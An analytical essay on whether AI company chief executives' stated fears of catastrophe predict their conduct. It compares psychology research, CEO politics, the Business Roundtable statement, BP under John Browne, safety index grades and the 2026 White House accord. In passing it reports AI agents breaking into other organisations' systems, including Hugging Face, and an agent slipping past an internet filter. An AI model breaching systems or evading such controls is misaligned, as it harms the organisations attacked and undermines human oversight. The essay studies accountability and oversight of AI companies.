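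The physicist Joseph Rotblat did stop working on the atomic bomb when his reason for building it no longer held. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic project. He later joined the Manhattan Project and left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but the scientists who stayed finished the bomb.

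## How well stated beliefs predict conduct in other fields

The physicist Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the atomic bomb when his reason for building it no longer held, but one case doesn't show how often people act on their beliefs. Psychologists have studied this for decades, usually by asking people about an attitude and then recording what they do. They report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the attitude doesn't help predict the behaviour and 1 if it predicts the behaviour perfectly.

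*Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies of how well people's attitudes predict their behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure.

Suppose 100 people favour an act, 100 do not, and half of the 200 go on to perform it. If the correlation between attitude and behaviour is 0.38, then 69 of the people who favour the act perform it, and so do 31 of those who do not. Someone who predicted each person's behaviour from their attitude would be wrong about three times in ten, compared with five in ten for someone tossing a coin.

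The correlation falls to 0.30 when social pressure and difficulty are each one standard deviation above average, a level higher than that of roughly five behaviours in six. A person will probably do what everyone around him pushes him to do, whether or not he wants to, and he may fail to do something very hard however much he wants to do it. A chief executive considering holding back a valuable model faces both problems, because investors and staff want him to release it and his company could lose its lead if he doesn't.

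Psychologists disagree about how the difficulty of an action affects the link between attitudes and behaviour. *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, which analysed five surveys on the environment, found an average correlation of 0.54 between the two. The correlation was weaker for extremely easy and extremely difficult behaviour, but the paper attributed this mainly to problems of method. One possible problem is that when almost nobody does something, there is very little variation in behaviour for attitudes to predict. This would still matter to someone deciding which leader to trust, because if almost none would give up a large lead, knowing which of them fear AI does not help much in finding one who would.

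### General fears and particular decisions

Attitudes predict a behaviour much better when they are about that behaviour. In 1979 Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard found that women's attitudes to contraception in general correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill, while a more specific measure of attitude correlated at 0.57. The table converts these correlations into percentages, again assuming that half the people favour the act and half perform it.

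| Correlation | Where it comes from | Share of those in favour who act | Share of the others who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | General attitude to contraception, and use of the pill | 54% | 46% |
| 0.30 | Average study, adjusted for high pressure and difficulty | 65% | 35% |
| 0.41 | Average study, at average pressure and difficulty | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| 0.57 | Specific attitude, and use of the pill | 78.5% | 21.5% |

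According to the review *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), general attitudes predict patterns of behaviour, not specific acts. A chief executive's stated belief that AI could kill us all is a general attitude, so it may predict fairly well how much safety research he funds over several years, but poorly whether he will release a particular model under pressure.

Kraus also found that people act more consistently on attitudes that are certain, stable and based on direct experience. The difference was about as large as the gap between correlations of 0.20 and 0.53. No chief executive has experienced an AI catastrophe, and Altman's worry about losing control of AI has faded and returned. But by the autumn of 2026 he and Amodei had both seen their own models break into other organisations' systems, so their fear may now influence their decisions more than it did in 2023.

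### Chief executives' politics

Chief executives have more power than most people to act on their attitudes. In *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013), M. K. Chin, Donald Hambrick and Linda Treviño studied 249 chief executives. They judged each executive's politics by his or her political donations in the ten years before taking the job. They then looked at corporate social responsibility, meaning what a company does for its workers, its neighbours and the environment beyond what it has to.

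Companies with liberal chief executives made more progress on social responsibility than those with conservative ones, and the difference was greater when the chief executive had more power. Liberal chief executives were also less inclined to cut these efforts after a bad year. A paper extract published by Social Science Space (2013) describes conservative chief executives as "fair weather supporters", who back such projects when they think the company can afford them.

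This supports the claim that a leader's beliefs matter. It suggests that some executives keep to their values when doing so is inconvenient, and that giving a leader more power increases the effect of his values. Later research has found similar patterns. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covered 751 chief executives and found that the more liberal ones ran companies with more responsible conduct and less irresponsible conduct. Bayat and Goergen (2025) studied heads of the largest listed American companies from 1997 to 2019 and found that conservatives were more likely to pay dividends, paid larger ones, and were more likely to buy back shares. So personal values seem to influence core financial decisions as well as charitable ones.

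But these values can influence conduct less when circumstances change. The 2019 study found that the effect of a chief executive's liberalism changed under a Democratic president. Becker's Hospital Review's *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility* reported that left-leaning executives' social responsibility efforts fell 18% when the president shared their politics. Perhaps they thought the government was now taking care of the problem. The head of an AI company might likewise relax once a regulator exists, even a weak one.

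Other people's values also affect how a company behaves. *Red, blue, and purple firms* found that employees' political donations predicted advances in social responsibility at Fortune 500 companies, while some studies have found no link between social responsibility and the chief executive's own politics. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, followed 823 American companies over 21 years and found that senior executives' politics shifted the longer they served, apparently because their colleagues influenced them. If beliefs about AI shift in the same way, executives could gradually become less worried after worried researchers leave.

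Boards don't choose chief executives at random, so none of this research can fully separate a leader's influence from the board's choice of a leader who suited the company. For example, a board that already wanted to spend money on social causes might have hired a liberal chief executive for that reason.

### The Business Roundtable statement

Public declarations have predicted conduct less well than donations have. On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of heads of large American companies, published a statement whose 181 signers committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Purpose of a Corporation*, the association said that its documents since 1997 had described companies as existing principally to serve their shareholders, and that this no longer matched what its members did.

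Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked the signers against government records. They compared 141 of the companies with 3,961 others, giving more weight to those most like the signers in size, finances and industry. In 2018 and 2020 a signer was 21.2 percentage points more likely than a comparable company to have been penalised in a given year for breaking a law or regulation. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signers also emitted more carbon for each dollar of revenue. After signing, they did not improve on any of these measures relative to the other companies.

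Some of the gap may come from size, since few companies are as big as Walmart, and inspectors have more to find at a company with thousands of sites. Size is a weaker explanation for the lack of improvement, because the signers were already large in 2018. But one or two years is a short time to change a company that big, especially during a pandemic.

For *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked 173 signatory companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said it was the chief executive and not the board. Boards normally approve important changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives didn't expect to change much. Most companies did not reply, but those that had consulted their boards had no obvious reason to be less willing to say so.

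Two years after the statement, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined more than 600 documents from 128 of the companies. Shareholders had sent 26 of them proposals about putting the statement into practice, and all 26 opposed the proposals. Most of the 26 told the regulator or their shareholders that signing had not required any change. The companies continued to pay directors partly in shares, and Bebchuk and Tallarita found no case in which a director's pay depended on how the company treated anyone other than shareholders.

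Before they signed the 2019 statement, the signers had worse records on labour and environmental law than other companies. This weakens a possible defence of the signers. The Business Roundtable says that the best chief executives had long been running their companies this way, and that the statement put their approach into words. If that were true of the signers, little change would be expected after 2019, but their earlier records should have been better than those of other companies.

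Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They argue that signing carried some risk of public shame for chief executives who later behaved badly, and that those who had not meant it were more likely to do so. Signers were somewhat more likely than other companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In one set of models, the difference was between 9.7 and 33 percentage points. The result became unreliable when they also counted companies that had only suspended or reduced their business there.

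Signers also had higher scores from a commercial agency that rates companies on social and environmental conduct. After 2019, their scores improved relative to other companies' for treatment of communities and, less clearly, for treatment of workers, but not for the environment. Dammann and Lawrence suggest that treating workers well is easier to combine with profit than costly emissions cuts are, which would mean that the statement predicted conduct best where the conduct cost companies least.

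### Why values and declarations give different results

The research on donations and on the Roundtable statement can both be right. Chin and his colleagues measured what executives had done with their own money before they had a company's reputation to protect. Although the donations were small sacrifices for people this rich, few people would donate to a party for ten years to improve their image in a job they did not yet have. The Roundtable statement was made for the public, and the 181 executives who signed it together could have had very different values.

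The two lines of research also measured conduct differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chin and his colleagues used social responsibility ratings from the agency KLD. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that KLD's successor also rated the Roundtable signers above comparable companies, even though the signers had broken more rules. They argue that such ratings mostly reward companies for publishing information about themselves. So Chin and his colleagues might have found a weaker effect of values if they had used government penalties instead.

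AI safety has the same difficulty. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether public evidence showed that they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year. A company that writes a lot about its precautions will do well on such a test whether or not the precautions work.

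### John Browne at BP

John Browne, who ran the oil company BP from 1995 to 2007, is a useful comparison because he publicly accepted that his industry's product was dangerous and continued to sell it. In a speech at Stanford University in May 1997, he argued that companies should act on climate change once they could no longer rule out a link with greenhouse gases. No other head of a major oil company had said this. BP had also left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions.

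The following year Browne acted on his belief by setting a specific target that outsiders could check. By 2010 BP would reduce greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations to 10% below their 1990 level. BP gave each of its businesses an emissions allowance and let them trade allowances, so that the cuts happened where they were cheapest. It met the target in 2001, nine years early, by wasting less energy and by burning off and venting less gas.

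Browne said that BP had met the target at no net cost. The target is therefore weaker evidence of what he would have sacrificed, since a chief executive who didn't care about the climate would also want to save gas he could sell. But Browne announced the target before he knew that meeting it would cost nothing, and his belief probably made him look for savings that other oil companies had overlooked.

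The target did not cover the far greater emissions from customers burning BP's oil. BP cut its own emissions by about 10 million tonnes a year. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so customers released as much by burning roughly nine days of BP's 2005 output. That output was around 2.5 million barrels a day, up from around 1.25 million in 1997. Most of the increase came from buying other producers, including Amoco and Arco, whose wells would presumably have kept pumping anyway. But Browne had also promised investors that production would grow, and his concern about climate change did not lead him to limit it.

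On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at all levels of BP. It found that cost-cutting and production pressure had weakened safety at the refinery, and that managers there did not encourage people to report bad news. BP had told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25% after it took over Amoco, the plant's previous owner.

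BP also asked a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that the company had paid attention to personal safety (preventing falls and vehicle accidents) but had neglected process safety (preventing explosions and major leaks). BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its plants were safe. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it saw its chatbot giving fewer harmful answers and concluded that its agents would not escape from a test.

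The panel believed that BP's American refineries would probably have been safer if Browne had led on process safety as he had on carbon emissions. This does not make him a hypocrite, because his warnings were about the climate. He had also inherited a plant in poor condition. But he was a capable executive who took climate change seriously and met his emissions target while his company neglected the more immediate danger at its refineries. A chief executive who worries about superintelligence could similarly neglect the security of this month's tests.

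### From common choices to rare ones

Most of this research covers ordinary choices by hundreds or thousands of people, while a few heads of AI companies may each face one or two decisions about a catastrophic model. That is too few people to calculate a useful correlation. A correlation from a larger group would also have to be interpreted differently for a rare act. In a hypothetical group of 100 leaders, 50 fear catastrophe and only ten would give up a commanding lead to prevent one. If the correlation between fear and sacrifice is 0.30, nine or ten of the 50 worried leaders would make the sacrifice, compared with at most one of the others. Fear would then be a very good indicator of who might hold back, but about four in five worried leaders would still go ahead.

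Stated beliefs are likely to predict conduct even less well among leaders who all chose to build AI, because their beliefs probably vary less than those of people in general. If they vary half as much, a correlation of 0.41 falls to about 0.22, assuming nothing else about the relationship changes.

On the other hand, many studies of attitudes involve students and choices that hardly matter to them. A chief executive who has thought about extinction for ten years may hold his belief much more firmly, and people tend to act on firm beliefs. He may also take more care over a decision that could kill millions than over a charitable programme. None of the studies shows how much difference either factor would make.

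Browne could measure BP's emissions every year and change course if they rose. Heads of AI companies can likewise check and correct many of their decisions, such as how much to spend on safety research. But they could not undo a release that caused a catastrophe, and they might never find out that a model they held back was safe.

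## What the five cases have in common and where they differ

Research on other fields cannot establish how the five AI leaders will behave, but the leaders can be roughly compared by their own records. Some steps listed as binding in the table come close to letting others stop or remove the leader but do not go that far.

| Leader | Strength and constancy of stated belief | Has he said that no single person should be trusted? | Binding steps | Largest cost accepted for safety | Clearest act against the stated belief |
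|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Strong in 2015, weaker by 2024, stronger again in 2026 | Yes, in 2023 | Works under a board that can dismiss him or reverse a release, though it could not keep him out in 2023 | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Opposing prior government approval in 2025, after proposing licences in 2023 |
| Amodei | Strong, and fairly constant since 2017 | Almost: he is uncomfortable that so few people decide | A trust that chooses some directors; outside evaluators who can publish but not block a release | Holding back Mythos for about four months | Withdrawing the promise to pause |
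| Hassabis | Constant, but milder than Amodei's or Musk's | Not quite: he argued that no single company should control AI | Obtained an ethics board that reportedly met once; sought legal independence and failed | None that outsiders can confirm | Releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card |
| Musk | Strong since 2014 | Only in private: he told OpenAI's other founders that he did not want absolute control | None known | Funding OpenAI while it was a non-profit | Releasing Grok 4 without a safety report |
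| Zuckerberg | Almost none | No such statement known | None known; he controls most of Meta's votes | Holding back Muse for several months, by his own account | Not applicable |

Some of these entries are debatable. A critic of Altman might call the release of Astra his clearest act against his stated belief. A defender of Amodei could say that withdrawing the promise to pause was consistent with his belief, since he thinks pausing alone would give the lead to less careful companies.

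The five have more in common than their public statements suggest. All of them chose to build frontier models, and none has given anyone outside his company a general power to block a release. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all said they could support a slowdown or a pause, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that this support was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others could verify. No company had promised to go first, though Anthropic has since done so, by about six weeks. Nobody had defined what would start or end a pause.

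Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which drew on the same index. The chief executives of three of these companies had signed the statement on extinction, so their stated belief did not prevent this. The institute found nothing in xAI's procedures that linked a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, so xAI had less of a commitment to weaken.

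### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a critic of the companies it grades. For the edition published in July 2026, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using company documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

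The institute lists 37 indicators but lets each expert decide how much weight to give them. It averages the experts' grades within each area and then averages the six area scores. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
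| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |

Anthropic came first with a mediocre grade, and the experts also criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. When an interviewer asked Amodei about one such strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. A chief executive can therefore have final authority over releasing a model and still not know how a customer uses it.

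From strongest and most constant stated belief to weakest, the leaders rank roughly Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg. In six of the ten pairs of leaders, the more worried leader has the better-graded company. Two lists in random order would agree on at least six pairs about 41% of the time. Musk's language would justify ranking him first, and then the belief ranking and the company grades agree on only five pairs, the average for random lists. Without Musk, they agree on five of the remaining six pairs, so the result depends heavily on him.

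A different measure of belief fits the grades much better. The chief executives of the top three companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and those of the bottom two did not. That would happen by chance one time in ten. But anyone who tries several measures of belief has a good chance of finding one that fits, and by this measure Musk is unworried. The grades and the signatures are also not fully independent, because one of the seven experts, David Krueger, initiated the statement.

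The comparison is partly circular because the index rewards warnings directly. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk and communicate their concerns. The effect is probably small, since the five companies stay in the same order if we convert the letter grades to numbers and leave out information sharing. However, the other areas also reward published plans and policies, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

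The grades are also somewhat out of date, because they do not account for the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 or the pauses that followed. xAI may have lost some credit by not answering the survey. The other four companies answered it, and xAI had done so for every earlier edition.

OpenAI, not the company that leads the index, scored highest when Jennifer Wang and colleagues rated how well companies had kept their commitments to the White House, so the order at the top depends on what the raters count. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, but its ratings would not be an independent check on the index because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence in that area. The institute's own experts did the grading.

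If the five companies ranked in exactly the same order on stated belief and on grades, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because that would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The match still would not show that belief caused the difference in grades, because the companies also differ in age, customers and resources. With only five companies, several of these explanations could fit the same order, and no calculation could determine which was right.

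The institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

### Steps a leader can and cannot undo

A leader who says that nobody should have so much power can give some of it away. How much that matters depends on who could take it back. The next table lists steps for giving up power, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

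| Step | Who could undo it | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary pause, or Zuckerberg's promise about computing power | The leader, alone or with people he manages | Criticise him if he breaks it |
| A company's safety framework | The company, by publishing a new version | Compare its conduct with its own rules |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Anthropic, though the public would probably notice | Publish what the evaluators find |
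| Anthropic's trust | A large enough majority of shareholders, under the 2023 terms | Choose and remove some directors |
| The OpenAI board's authority over Altman | Not Altman on paper, though staff and investors overcame it in 2023 | Dismiss him or reverse a release |
| A law | Legislators or courts | Punish a company or block a release, if the law says so |

When Altman said in 2023 that no one person should be trusted, he was referring to the board's existing power to fire him. After the board used that power, he took part in choosing who would hold it next. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Altman could propose that change himself, and it would limit his authority more than his statements have.

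Amodei has done more to act on his words, since he can't abolish the trust on his own and Anthropic can't take back anything METR has published. Anthropic also can't recover the months of lead it gave up with Mythos. Giving up that lead is useful evidence about one past decision, but it doesn't limit later ones.

Hassabis asked for limits earlier than anyone else, but only Google could grant them. Musk told his co-founders that he did not want absolute control of AGI, but they feared that the structure he was negotiating for would give it to him. Zuckerberg has kept control of Meta, but he is not known to have said that nobody should have such power, so he has not broken a promise by keeping it.

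### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an independent auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

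The monitoring covers training as well as release, which is an advantage over the pre-release tests Hassabis proposed in July.

The accord is only slightly harder to undo than a company's own safety framework. It is voluntary, and its text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The embarrassment of withdrawing in front of the president may deter some companies, but a board committee is a weak check on Zuckerberg while he controls most of the votes that elect the board. Signing the accord also does not distinguish the worried leaders from the others, since companies led by both signed it. Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier that each laboratory could act alone. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the White House he stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology.

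By early December the signatories had agreed mainly on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date as well. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), drawing on Semafor's reporting, said the companies and the government had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. No deadline had passed by then, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet their commitments.

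The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. They may therefore help write the standards that their own auditors apply. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and points to a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from strict rules about who may do them, but her question is fair. California passed laws in the autumn that create a process for validating AI auditors.

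Working together may also create antitrust problems. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A leader who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would therefore have some reason to ask for a law instead of a private agreement. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that contains many of the accord's principles. If it passed, similar commitments would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill.

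### What set off the delays of 2026

The longest delays that companies attributed to safety did not follow a public incident. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for about four months, and in April it gave access only to a handful of trusted organisations, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Zuckerberg says Meta delayed Muse for several months. The similar lengths are weak evidence that he and Amodei are equally worried, because both figures come from the chief executives themselves and Anthropic could wait without losing its lead.

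OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, though two months of security failures had probably made the company more cautious. Anthropic also began its six-week delay in training on its own initiative, by Amodei's account. No comparable decision by Musk is publicly known.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for two to several weeks in the summer in response to incidents. Meta reported a similar break-in in early August but is not known to have paused training. This fits the idea that leaders who worry about catastrophic risk react more strongly. However, OpenAI's incident became a public scandal, so even a chief executive without that worry might have paused work.

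OpenAI's second main response was much faster than its first. The company announced its first training pause about four weeks after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. In September, a much wider pause came no more than five days after an agent slipped past an internet filter. Altman had written about loss of control again in between, which might explain the difference. But a senator had also opened an investigation, and companies usually react faster to a second failure than to a first.

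Outside bodies could act quickly whatever the chief executive believed. According to NDTV, the US government cited national security when it blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners on 12 June, and it lifted the ban on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute describes an export-control order that suspended Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, within days of its public release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. X restricted Grok's image editing within days of Ofcom opening an investigation in January.

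A chief executive's belief seems most likely to matter before anything has gone wrong, when nobody outside the company is demanding a delay. Mythos is the best example of this, although Muse gives the strongest reason to doubt it. Once a regulator or a public scandal forces a decision, the chief executive's belief explains less of the outcome.

### Public trust

Only a minority of young Americans trust the leaders of AI companies to act responsibly on AI, whether or not those leaders warn of catastrophe. In August 2026, CNBC polled more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives. Altman had the trust of 31%, Musk 30%, Zuckerberg 29%, Google's Sundar Pichai 26% and Amodei 24%, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft ranked first with 35%. The poll did not include Hassabis.

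Amodei thus had the lowest trust of these five men, although his company has the highest safety grade. Fame may explain part of this. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 69% did not trust Altman, 70% did not trust Musk and 71% did not trust Zuckerberg. For each man, the shares who did and did not trust him add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no separate category for people who had never heard of him. The one-point gaps between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are too small to be meaningful in a poll of this size.

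Polls of all adults found similar doubts, though they did not cover individual leaders. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. By then 69% had followed the news that major companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most people had heard the warnings and most still had doubts, though the poll can't show whether trust would have been even lower without the warnings.

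About ten days later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted to require the companies to meet independent safety standards. Sada El-Balad's *استطلاع* reports that 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have worried about human survival while having little or no trust in the executives who warn about the threat.
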